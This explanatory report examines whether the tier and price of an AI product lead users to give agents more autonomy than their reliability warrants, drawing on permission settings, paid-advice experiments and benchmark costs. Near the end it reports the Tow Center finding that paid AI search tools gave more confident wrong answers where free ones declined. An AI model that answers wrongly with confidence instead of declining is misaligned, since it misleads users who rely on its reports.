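# How product tier and pricing shape users' miscalibrated trust in AI agents

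## What do free, paid and enterprise AI products sell, and when is trust in them mistaken?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases, rather than only answering questions. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell agents in subscription products that come in several versions, or tiers: free, paid by an individual, and enterprise, which an organisation buys for its staff.

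Users decide how much autonomy to give an agent, meaning how much it may do without a person approving or checking it first. A user who thinks well of an expensive agent may give it a lot. Whether people give more expensive agents more autonomy than those agents deserve is an open question. No published experiment appears to have varied only an agent's price or tier and then measured the autonomy people gave it, so any answer has to rely on related evidence.

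### How users set an agent's autonomy

The most cautious users approve each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode for this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files freely but must ask permission before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. ChatGPT has a comparable setting, "Always ask", for the outside accounts that people connect to it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the setting covers both reading information and making changes.

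Approving every step is slow, so both vendors also let users approve by category. When Claude Code prompts for permission to run a software test, the user can approve it once, or approve it and turn off future prompts for that command. According to Anthropic, the program saves the second choice as a rule for later sessions in the same project. ChatGPT users can allow all actions that only read data, or all actions that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk.

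Users can also let an agent act without approving anything. Anthropic recommends its "bypass permissions" mode only for isolated machines where the agent cannot do damage. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") warns that the company's equivalent, "full access", "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that a bug in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wiped personal files from Mac computers in 2026. OpenAI said the bug affected only machines with full access switched on.

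A newer setting, which falls between these, has a second AI model review the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and, by late November 2026, had made it the normal starting mode for Claude Code on every plan, though it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Two months earlier, individual plans and small teams started in auto mode while Enterprise started in Manual, so the most expensive tier began with the least autonomy. OpenAI similarly prevents members of organisation-managed workspaces from giving a connected app a standing "always allow". Comparisons of autonomy across tiers need to account for these defaults, because leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of how much a user trusts the agent.

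### What changes from tier to tier

OpenAI's individual plans range from free to $200 a month. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that the Plus plan, one step above the more basic paid plan, Go, costs $20 a month. According to OpenAI, a Premium seat on the Business plan costs $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing, and Enterprise customers negotiate their price. The table compares Anthropic's plan pages from late November 2026 with OpenAI's *Pricing* page from June 2026. OpenAI has since replaced the models on its page.

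| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Free: the smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet. Pro adds Opus, and Fable for extra credits. Max and Ultra include some use of Fable. | Free: a fast model and a small reasoning model. Plus adds the full reasoning model; Pro adds a stronger version. |
| Usage limits | Max has 5 times Pro's weekly allowance, Ultra 10 times. | Pro has 5 or 20 times the usage of Plus. |
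| Agent features | Claude Code, a browser agent and scheduled tasks start at Pro. | Codex is limited on Free, larger on Plus and largest on Pro. |
| Training on customers' data | Individual plans: users can opt out. Team and Enterprise: none by default. | Free: users can opt out. Business and Enterprise: none by default. |
| Administrator controls | Team has single sign-on and spending controls. Enterprise adds audit logs and role-based access. | Business has single sign-on and spending controls. Enterprise adds role-based access. |
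| Support and contract | Large Enterprise customers get consultation and dedicated support. | Eligible Enterprise customers get round-the-clock support, service-level agreements and custom legal terms. |

Neither vendor promises on these pages that an agent will complete a specific share of its tasks correctly. OpenAI comes closest with "more complex and accurate image creation" on Plus, but that claim gives no figure and isn't about agents. Service-level agreements usually cover the availability of a service and the speed of support, though the term can sound like a promise of correct work. OpenAI gives no task success rate beside it.

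Some paid features could still make an agent more reliable, most obviously a stronger model. Higher message limits matter too. According to Michigan Public, free ChatGPT users dropped to a weaker model after sending more than ten messages in five hours, while Plus subscribers could send up to 1,280 a day. Buyers therefore have some reason to read a higher price as a sign of higher quality, at least when moving from a free plan to a paid one.

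At higher tiers, price is less closely tied to how well the agent performs. Enterprise plans differ from good individual plans mostly in data access, control over features and legal terms. An audit log helps a company find an agent's mistakes and may limit the damage, but it does not make mistakes less frequent. The most expensive tier does not guarantee the strongest model either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, $20 subscribers received it in the company's agent products, though not in the ordinary chat window, Notebookcheck reported. In Enterprise workspaces it was off until an administrator enabled it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, so an employee on the more expensive plan could have been working with a weaker agent. Developers who pay Anthropic by usage can choose a mode that Anthropic advertises as faster, at twice the standard price.

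### Who pays

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The share of users on a paid plan was 34% for Claude, 32% for ChatGPT, 28% for Microsoft's Copilot and 18% for Google's Gemini. Employers or schools supplied most of Copilot's paid plans, and only 28% were personal purchases. Among ChatGPT's paying users, 79% paid for the plan themselves.

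These shares are probably too high for the public at large. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, recruited respondents through an online survey panel and weighted the results to match the age and education of American AI users. Michigan Public cites the Bank of America Institute's finding, based on bank records, that about 3% of households were paying for AI in February 2026. Zou's figures imply that roughly a fifth of AI users buy a ChatGPT plan themselves, which would be about a tenth of all adults even if only half of adults used AI. The two estimates measure different things in different months, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the panel over-represents people who pay.

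The split between personal and employer plans matters more here than the exact totals. Someone who spends $20 or $200 a month knows the price and may want to feel that the money was well spent. An office worker with Copilot may have no idea what the licence costs. If that worker trusts the agent too much, the cause is more likely to be the word "enterprise", or the employer's apparent approval, than the price. (Zou also asked which providers people trust, but those rankings compare brands, not tiers.)

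### Trust, reliance and reliability

Research on mistaken trust in machines began with autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that set much of the field's vocabulary, defined trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A person trusts an AI agent when they believe it will do the task properly, and relies on it when they accept its output, skip checks or grant it permissions.

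Calibration is the match between trust and what the system deserves. Lee and See compared trust with a system's capabilities. For agents, it is better to compare trust with reliability, which is how often the agent does a given task correctly and within its instructions over repeated attempts. Capability is the hardest task an agent can do at all. An agent that once built a working online shop from a one-line request is capable of doing so, but if it manages six such requests in ten, its reliability on them is 60%. A user deciding whether to check the next shop needs to know the agent's reliability. Overreliance occurs when trust exceeds reliability and the user accepts something that a justified check would have stopped.

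How much people trust an agent does not fully determine how much they rely on it. A worker facing a deadline may accept an agent's output without much confidence in it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats reliance as a separate behavioural construct. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also cites evidence that people's reported trust can differ from their actual reliance. High survey ratings from paying customers are therefore weak evidence that they have stopped checking their agent's work.

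People seldom know how reliable an agent is, so they judge it by whatever signs they have. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025) call these signs cues and point out that some, such as a university's logo on a chatbot, can change how people see a system without changing how it performs. A price or tier name could do the same. Unlike a logo, though, it sometimes does come with a better model, which makes it harder to say when a user has been misled.

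### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People may trust more expensive products more than cheap ones. A researcher could establish this just by comparing users' trust across tiers, and a difference would not be cause for alarm. As *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes, it is rational to trust a system more when you judge it to be more accurate.

High trust in more expensive products does not by itself show that people trust them more than their reliability warrants, which is a stronger claim. A user who expects an agent to succeed 85% of the time is overconfident if the true rate is 80% and underconfident if it is 90%, so someone has to measure the agent's success rate on the tasks in question.

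Comparing paying users with free users can't by itself show that price or tier causes extra trust, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Paying users may have subscribed because they already thought well of the product, they may have practised more, and the vendor may have started them in a different permission mode. A clean test would give two groups the same agent, tell one group that it comes from a free plan and the other that it comes from a $200 plan, and compare what each group lets it do. Any difference would be a tier effect, meaning a change in trust or autonomy that the tier or price causes while reliability stays the same. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual experiment on appropriate trust, in which researchers instead vary how trustworthy the system is and observe whether reliance changes accordingly.

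None of these claims implies the others. A high price might raise the trust of a user who had underrated a good agent. The causal claim would then be true, but the user would be better calibrated. Or subscribers might trust their agent far too much because of a run of early successes, even if price had no effect.

### When skipping a check pays

How much trust is too much depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that checking an agent's work on a task costs $5 of the user's time and catches every failure, while a failure that slips through costs $50. Leave aside the cost of redoing a failed task, which the user bears either way. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, skipping the check costs on average (1 − *p*) × $50 per task. That is less than $5 only when *p* is above 90%. In general, with a checking cost *c* and a failure cost *L*, skipping pays only if

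*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

A user who believes that a paid agent succeeds 95% of the time expects failures in unchecked work to cost $2.50 a task. Checking costs $5 a task, so the user sensibly stops checking. If the true success rate is 85%, failures cost $7.50 a task. The user then loses $2.50 a task compared with checking, or $250 over a hundred tasks, while expecting to save the same amount.

A wrong belief about the agent's reliability does harm here only when it puts the user on the wrong side of the 90% threshold for checking. Someone who believes the agent is 88% reliable when it is actually 80% reliable still checks its work and loses nothing. But a user who underestimates the agent, believing 85% when the truth is 95%, wastes $2.50 a task on checks.

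The threshold depends on how much a failure costs and how well the reviewer catches failures. If a failure costs only $20, the threshold falls to 75%, and the user with the 85% agent is right to let it run. If the reviewer notices only half of the failures, the same $5 check brings half the benefit, and the threshold in the original example falls to 80%. So no single level of autonomy can be right for a whole tier, whatever its price.

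Suppose, finally, that the same user also has a free agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If the user didn't check its work, failures would cost $15 a task, twice as much as with the paid agent. The user is right to trust the paid agent more, and may be right to pay for it, since it leaves fewer tasks to redo. In Lee and See's terms, this user's trust has some resolution, meaning that it distinguishes between better and worse systems to some degree, but it is poorly calibrated. The paid agent's 85% success rate is still below the 90% at which the user could reasonably stop checking.

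## Does a higher price make people trust the same advice or product more?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether an AI agent's product tier affects how much people trust it, but researchers have run similar experiments on advice and, to some extent, on consumer goods. They vary what people pay, keep the quality the same, and measure how much people trust or follow what they get.

### How a price could change trust

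People often try to get their money's worth from something they have already paid for, even though the money is gone either way. Economists call this money a sunk cost. In a 1980 example from Richard Thaler, a family drives through a snowstorm to a basketball game because they paid $40 for the tickets, but would have stayed home if the tickets had been free. Similarly, a subscriber who pays $200 a month for an agent might accept its work because rejecting it would mean admitting that the money was wasted.

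People also treat price as a sign of quality. They can make this price-quality inference without paying anything themselves. Someone who gets a $200 plan free through a friend, for example, can still conclude that it must be good. The inference is often sensible, and misleads people only when the product is worse than its price suggests.

A high price can also raise users' expectations, which then affect how they experience the product. A user who expects good work may remember the successes and excuse the failures. These expectations are hard to correct because they distort the user's impression of how well the product works.

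A rival explanation is selection, in which people who already trust an agent more are more likely to pay for it. Suppose half of an agent's users think it is 95% reliable and the other half think it is 80% reliable. If only the first half subscribe, paying users will rate the agent 15 points higher than free users do, even though the price changed no one's opinion. Researchers can rule out selection by deciding themselves who pays.

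### Equally good advice, free or for a fee

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked participants, most of them students, to guess the dates of events in American history, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Participants answered each question alone, then again with the option of seeing someone else's guess. Gino told them that this guess came from a randomly chosen earlier participant. She excluded history majors, so the advice was on average about as good as the participants' own answers. The advice was the same whether it was free or cost money.

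The outcome was the shift rate, or how far people move from their first answer toward the advice. A student who first answers 1950, sees the advice 1970 and settles on 1965 has moved 15 of the 20 years, a shift rate of 0.75. When two people are equally well informed, averaging their guesses usually gives the best answer, so the ideal shift rate in these experiments was about 0.5.

| Experiment | How people came to pay | Shift rate, free advice | Shift rate, paid advice |
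|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (73 people) | They chose to buy advice for $4 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 (88 people) | Gino charged everyone $4 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3, low fee (84 people) | They asked for advice, and a coin toss decided whether it cost $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 3, high fee (84 people) | The same, with a fee of $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

People gave slightly too little weight to free advice, about the right amount to $1 advice, and too much to advice that cost $2 or $4.

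Selection could explain much of the first experiment's result. Almost everyone accepted free advice, but only 41 of the 73 students bought it. A correct answer earned 40 cents, so a buyer needed ten extra correct answers out of fifteen to recover the $4 price. Anyone who bought on those terms probably thought highly of the advice. However, Gino found that buyers had been no less confident in their first answers than the other students, and that the same buyers had a shift rate of only about 0.4 when the advice was free.

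The second experiment is more convincing because participants had no choice about paying. The third is better still in one respect, because only people who wanted advice received it and chance decided which of them paid. People who had risked a $2 fee but got the advice free followed it somewhat more than those who had risked only $1 (0.47 against 0.38). This difference may be due to chance, but it may also reflect selection, since people willing to risk a higher fee probably do want the advice more.

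Gino attributes the effect to sunk cost, partly because the higher fee had the larger effect and partly because participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy did not explain it. The second reason is weak because the ratings may have been a poor measure. They had almost no correlation with how far people followed the advice (0.02), yet people presumably give more weight to advice they consider accurate.

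Some of the statistics also have weaknesses. Gino calls the comparison among buyers in the first experiment the core test of the hypothesis, but its degrees of freedom imply that it used only 10 of the 41 buyers. Another analysis, of 1,520 separate answers, estimated the effect of paying at 0.25. The scoring also counted a student who moved away from the advice by more than the original gap as having followed it completely. Scores above 1 made up only 3% of answers in the first experiment, and the result held when they were removed.

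A more serious worry is that the data may be unreliable. Journals have retracted other papers by Gino because of problems with the data. No public finding of misconduct appears to concern the 2008 paper, but Gino was its only author, so no co-author can vouch for how the data were gathered. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a web page about where this paper's data came from, has space for a statement from the author, but Gino had not posted one. The paid-advice effect therefore needs evidence from other researchers.

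### People who had no choice about paying

*Paying is Believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2013) is the best independent test. In it, 166 students bet on which of two states, Left or Right, was the true one, knowing that Right had a 60% chance. In about half the rounds, they could also see a ball drawn from an urn of five, which held three black balls if the state was Right and one if it was Left. The other balls were white. A black ball raised the chance of Right to about 82%, and a white ball lowered it to about 43%.

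Each student then chose a number. The best choice was 80 for someone certain of Right, 20 for someone certain of Left, and a number in between for someone unsure. One group of 65 could see the ball for free, another 65 could buy a look for about 22 euro cents, and a third group of 36 had to pay that same fee. The third group should resemble the buyers if payment itself matters, and the group that paid nothing if all that matters is who chooses to buy.

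| Average choice | Free | Chose to pay | Had to pay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a black ball | 66.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74 |
| After a white ball | 41.8 | 38.0 | 35.3 | 44 |
| No ball | 54.9 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 58.5 |

The group that had to pay behaved like the buyers. These students moved about 30% further from their choices without a ball than the free group did after a black ball, and nearly 60% further after a white one. The group is small, but both differences are statistically significant. The information was identical and its value easy to work out, so the students had no reason to think the paid balls were better.

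Whether payment improved people's decisions depended on what they would have done otherwise. After a black ball, the free group adjusted too little, and payment brought people closer to the best choice. After a white ball, the free group had already gone slightly past the best choice, and payment pushed people further off. In the published version, *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) stress that paying can bring beliefs closer to what probability theory prescribes. Charging for an AI agent could therefore correct one user's excessive suspicion but make another user too trusting.

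Two earlier studies offer similar but less clear evidence. In *Improving judgement with prepaid expert advice*, Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) asked people to estimate the prices of backpacks and let them promise an adviser part of their winnings. Gino reports that committing money to an expert made people use the advice more and estimate more accurately. Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006) also found that people used expert advice more when they had paid for it in advance. But because the advisers were experts, paying them may have reinforced a belief that their advice was valuable. In the backpack study that belief was correct, so people were right to rely on the advice more.

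The evidence on ordinary products is mixed. Robalo and Sayag cite an experiment in which theatregoers who were randomly given discounts on their season tickets attended fewer performances, as the sunk-cost explanation predicts. They also cite trials of water disinfectant and bed nets in developing countries, in which price had only weak effects on use.

The marketing researcher Dilip Soman found that people give more weight to money they have already spent on something than to time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated Soman's work with 821 Americans and confirmed a difference between time and money in the first study. A monthly fee might therefore influence a user more than an afternoon spent setting up a free agent.

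### When someone else pays

Many people use an agent that their employer bought. If sunk costs affect only the person who paid, these users should be immune.

In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola (2018) found that participants changed their choices in response to money someone else had spent. *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a scenario in which participants imagined being full after two bites of a very rich cake. They were more likely to say they would finish it if it had cost $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away than if it had cost $15 on sale nearby, even when a friend had bought it. In a later version, the buyer was a friend, a colleague or a stranger, and closeness made no obvious difference.

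An employer's spending could easily have the same effect as a friend's. Employees who know that their company has spent a lot on AI licences may feel obliged to find the agent useful. However, Olivola told participants what the cake had cost. Office workers who don't know the price of a licence have no specific amount to feel obliged by, although a manager could give them one by talking about the size of the investment.

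The scenarios also measured what people said they would do, which is less reliable than observing what they do. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a later preprint, calls the behavioural evidence for sunk-cost effects "limited and inconsistent" and says nobody had previously tested the interpersonal version on real behaviour. Olivola's result makes an employer effect plausible, but it is weaker evidence than experiments in which people spent money and acted on what they got.

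### The highest bids for the worst forecasts

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and the most direct challenge to the paid-advice effect. In the experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw a series of charts, each showing a year of an American stock's price, and forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one point.

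The students could then buy a second opinion before forecasting again. Some were offered a machine-learning algorithm's forecast, some the average forecast of 198 qualified financial analysts, and some the average forecast of 233 students like themselves. Each student knew of only one source and had no information about its track record.

Participants first stated the most they would pay per forecast, from 0 to 10 points. The computer then drew a random price for each chart. If the price was no higher than the participant's bid, the participant bought the advice at that price. This procedure rewards honest bids, because the bid decides whether people buy but not how much they pay.

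| Source of advice | Average bid | Shift rate | Points gained on the second forecast, with advice | Gain after paying for the advice | Highest bid that would not lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 | 0 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

Participants bid the most for the algorithm's advice, although it helped them least. They bid clearly more for both the algorithm and the analysts than for fellow students, whose forecasts were about as good as the analysts', but the difference between bids for the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant. Participants moved their own forecasts most of the way toward the algorithm's and gained almost nothing from it. On charts where they had no advice, they improved by half a point just by trying again.

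The price did not cause this apparent overreliance. Within each group, people who bid more did not follow the advice more. The random prices are a better test because chance made some people pay more than others for the same advice. An earlier analysis of this experiment compared those prices with the shift rate, holding bids constant, and found no effect for any source. Its estimates implied that paying five extra points changed the shift rate by about 0.025 at most.

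These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because everyone who received a forecast in the experiment by Hanaki and colleagues had paid for it. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of paying more, but not of paying at all. The amounts were also tiny, with 10 points worth 60 yen, well under a dollar. Shift rates were already at 0.8, which left little room for participants to rely more on the algorithm or the analysts. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that reliance rises steadily with price. If sunk costs matter, going from free to paid may affect reliance more than going from $20 to $200.

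The researchers ran a second experiment, with 201 participants, to test whether better information would correct the bids. In the first experiment, participants saw results only after ten charts. In the second, they made a new bid on each of 20 charts and then saw how the advice had performed, whether or not they had bought it. The feedback included the effect on their net earnings. Participants first earned their spending money by completing a tedious on-screen slider task, so that they would not treat it as a windfall.

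Opening bids were lower than before, at about 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts among participants who read a full description of the source. Bids fell further over the rounds but stayed too high. Participants raised their bids for the algorithm when its forecasts had improved their accuracy, but gave little weight to whether the improvement had been worth the price. Their own forecasts improved by about two points between the first ten rounds and the last ten. Participants were still paying for the algorithm in those last rounds, although it no longer measurably helped them.

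Subscribers could fall into the same habit. Someone who asks each month whether a paid agent has been useful will often say yes, even if a free one would have done the job just as well.

In the second experiment, participants relied more on the algorithm's advice when they bid more for it. Each extra point bid went with a shift rate 0.03 to 0.06 higher. There was no such link for the analysts. But the researchers did not assign the bids, so selection is the obvious explanation: a participant who thinks well of the algorithm on a particular chart will both bid more and follow it more. Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of reliance, because participants bid similar amounts for both sources but followed the analysts considerably more, with shift rates of 0.71 to 0.77 against 0.59 to 0.62 for the algorithm.

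Paying an adviser a large amount can even make people less likely to take the advice. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) had 1,503 people complete two tasks, then offered them the chance to submit a higher-scoring person's answers instead of their own. Participants knew exactly how much switching would improve their chance of a bonus, yet they refused about a quarter of the time. They accepted good advice 5.5 percentage points less often when the high scorer had received $100 rather than 50 cents.

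Ronayne and Sgroi attribute this result partly to envy, so it is a poor guide to software prices. The participants did not pay the $100, and few people feel envy over a subscription. The experiment's finding about sunk costs is more relevant to AI. People who were prone to the sunk-cost fallacy were less willing to give up answers they had worked on themselves. The least susceptible accepted good advice 16 to 21 percentage points more often than the most susceptible. Sunk costs can therefore make people less likely to accept an agent's work, as well as more likely. For example, a programmer might reject an agent's rewrite of code that took a weekend to write.

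### Expectations without payment

Expectations can affect results even when a product does nothing. In *Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions* (Shiv, Carmon and Ariely, 2005), students bought an energy drink that supposedly sharpened the mind. Those who bought it at a discount then solved fewer word puzzles than those who paid full price. The price seems to have affected their performance, not only their opinion of the drink.

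In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect without a price. They told people that an AI system was adapting word puzzles to help them, when no such system existed. Participants expected to do better with the imaginary help and still believed in it afterward. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this correlation cannot show that the expectations were the cause.

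The belief that AI improves performance is hard to change. In *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"*, Kloft and colleagues (2024) told some participants that the AI would make their performance worse, but these participants still expected to do better with it. If people already assume that any AI will help, a high price may raise their expectations less.

Expectations may also affect how much risk people take, which is closer to the decision to let an agent work unsupervised. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa and colleagues (2023) convinced participants that a device was boosting their mental abilities. Those who expected more from the device took more risks in a card game. The experiment was small and the device was not an agent, but participants acted on their confidence rather than just reporting it.

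None of these AI studies varied a price, and no published study appears to have shown people identical AI output under different model names. The closest evidence is a 2009 experiment by Önkal and others, cited by Hanaki and colleagues, in which people relied less on a stock forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same forecast came from a human expert. A label alone can therefore change reliance. But attitudes to algorithms have varied a good deal between studies, so the direction and size of that effect are weak evidence of how a label such as "Pro" or "Enterprise" would change reliance.

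Company names may also work as labels. Zou found that 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it ranked it among the three AI platforms they trusted most. The figure for Gemini was 60%. These people had presumably formed their opinion from the companies' reputations, news or friends. Claude, which is less widely known, was in the top three for only 41% of non-users who had heard of it, but for 76% of its users.

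Zou concludes that Claude has to earn trust through use, while its larger rivals inherit some of theirs. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot establish this, because people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. The same selection problem arises with price. Even a gap as large as the 35 points between users and non-users could come from the product, the price or differences in who became a customer, and the survey does not show which.

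Zou's rankings were also mainly meant to measure whether people thought a company would handle their information responsibly, rather than whether they trusted an agent's work. They are relative, too, so a person can rank ChatGPT third out of eight without trusting it much. When Zou asked about trust in AI generally, only 35% to 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted it. The age groups most likely to pay were not the most trusting. Among 35- to 44-year-olds, 39% paid for a plan and 34% trusted AI, while among people over 65, 24% paid and 39% trusted AI. The comparison is rough because the oldest group had only 72 members, but it gives no sign that paying and trusting go together.

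### From advice to agents that act

People who receive advice usually have their own answer to compare it with. In the history experiments, having their own answers kept students from moving even halfway toward free advice. A user who hands a whole task to an agent often has no answer of their own, so they may accept the agent's work more readily than the students accepted a stranger's guess, regardless of the agent's price.

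The sunk-cost evidence applies best to a user's decision whether to accept an agent's finished work. It applies less to permission settings, because a subscriber who wants value for money can give the agent more tasks and still review every one. Turning off approval prompts gets more work out of the agent per hour, which might appeal to someone with an expensive plan, but none of these experiments measured such a choice.

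Timing also matters. Participants in the experiments paid seconds or minutes before they used the advice. A subscriber may have paid three weeks ago, by automatic renewal, and can cancel before the next charge. They may not be thinking about the fee when the agent asks for permission to delete a folder.

Prices in the market may raise trust more than these experiments suggest. Gino told participants where the advice came from, Robalo and Sayag's students could see what was in the urn, and Hanaki and colleagues set prices at random, so participants had no good reason to infer quality from price. People choosing between AI plans do have good reason to, because paid plans often include better models, so some of the increase in their trust would be justified.

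The experiments also involved lower stakes. A bad guess about the Cuban missile crisis cost a student 40 cents, while an agent with access to a company's files can do irreversible damage. That risk might make even a devoted subscriber cautious, but the experiments cannot show whether this caution would outweigh the effect of having paid.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect Gino found, if it carried over unchanged to AI agents, would alter the behaviour of users who were already close to letting the agent work alone. Take the earlier example, in which a user should stop checking an agent's work only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Suppose the user's own estimate for a task is 82% and the agent reports 96% confidence. With the shift rate of 0.42 that Gino found for free advice, the user ends up at about 88% and keeps checking. With the rate of 0.62 for paid advice, the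 user ends up at about 91% and stops. A warier user who starts at 75% would reach only 88% even with the paid agent, and would keep checking.

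## Are more expensive AI products more reliable?

Customers may be right to trust a paid agent more than a free one, because paid plans usually give access to stronger models, which finish more tasks. But a stronger model can also make more mistakes that users don't notice, and some very cheap models match expensive ones at some kinds of work.

### What more money buys

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. Many of the tests involve agents, including one that measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the agent's change to the code. The company also calculates each model's cost per task at the prices developers pay for usage.

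The table draws on Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and the company's page on its top-ranked model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
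| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 28 | $0.58 |

Among the top three models, the more expensive ones score higher. Muse Wonder costs about fifty times as much per task as Muse Ember and scores 8 points more. Fable costs nearly four times as much as Muse Wonder and scores 21 points more.

Subscribers pay for a plan that determines which models they can use, not for each task. Anthropic's Pro plan, for example, adds Opus to the free plan's Haiku and Sonnet. At their highest effort settings, Haiku 5.5 scores 36 and Opus 5.5 scores 58. Sonnet presumably scores in between, so people who already use it gain less from upgrading. Still, Pro subscribers have good reason to expect better work than the free plan delivers.

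The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of what such scores mean for a customer. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5.

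Price was a good guide in that comparison. Vendors charge developers by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. Fable costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, twice the prices that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists for Opus. Fable also succeeded on about twice as many projects, although the full cost of a project also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

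Fable still fell short on almost six projects in ten. By the rule from the first section, skipping the check would make sense only if a check cost more than 59% of what a failure costs. For Opus, the threshold is 79%. Few clients would have checking costs that high, so most should review every project from either model. The index sets a high bar, since work can fall below a professional's standard and still be useful, and agents do better on easier tasks. But customers who pay for Fable because it succeeds twice as often don't yet have a reason to stop reviewing its work, even if they have reason to give it more.

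### Where price is a poor guide

Among the cheapest models in the table, a higher price doesn't reliably come with a higher score. GLM-5.3-Flash costs about four times as much per task as Muse Ember and scores 8 points lower. Haiku costs almost three times as much as Ember for the same score.

A buyer comparing list prices would not have seen that difference, because ordinary input and output cost the same for Haiku and Ember. Ember costs less to run partly because it writes about a third as many tokens. Its price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse, is also 60% lower.

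The best buy also changes with the task. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's knowledge-work tests, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember scored 68.1%, level with both Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A customer who needs only that kind of work would gain nothing by paying fifty times as much for Muse Wonder. In coding, Ember scored higher than Haiku on one test (40.9% to 32.8%) and lower on another (27.2% to 34.9%).

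Price is also a poor guide when customers compare models released at different times. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for its weaker predecessor, Fable 5.1. Someone who took the higher price as a sign of quality would have picked Fable 5.1.

Even an accurate score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, which users need to know before giving it autonomy. Suppose two agents each score 68% on a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 68 tasks and fails the other 32. The second has a 68% chance of completing each task, so users can't predict which ones it will fail. Once users learn which tasks the first agent can handle, they can leave it alone with those, but they have to check everything the second one does.

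Avoiding false answers counts for only 5% of the Intelligence Index, so a model that improved by 40 percentage points on this measure would gain just 2 points on the index. Buyers who choose by the overall score could easily end up with a model that answers more questions correctly but also makes up more answers.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

An early test of paid and free AI products found this pattern. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, including two paid ones, Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month). They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked it to identify the article, its publisher and its web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the source in its first three results.

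Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries. The two paid products gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, Perplexity and Grok 2, but also had higher error rates. The researchers attribute this mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite answer where the free ones declined.

These results are compatible because a tool can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. The invented figures below show what could happen with 100 questions.

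| | Free tool | Paid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 45 |
| Declined | 25 | 5 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 60% | 53% |

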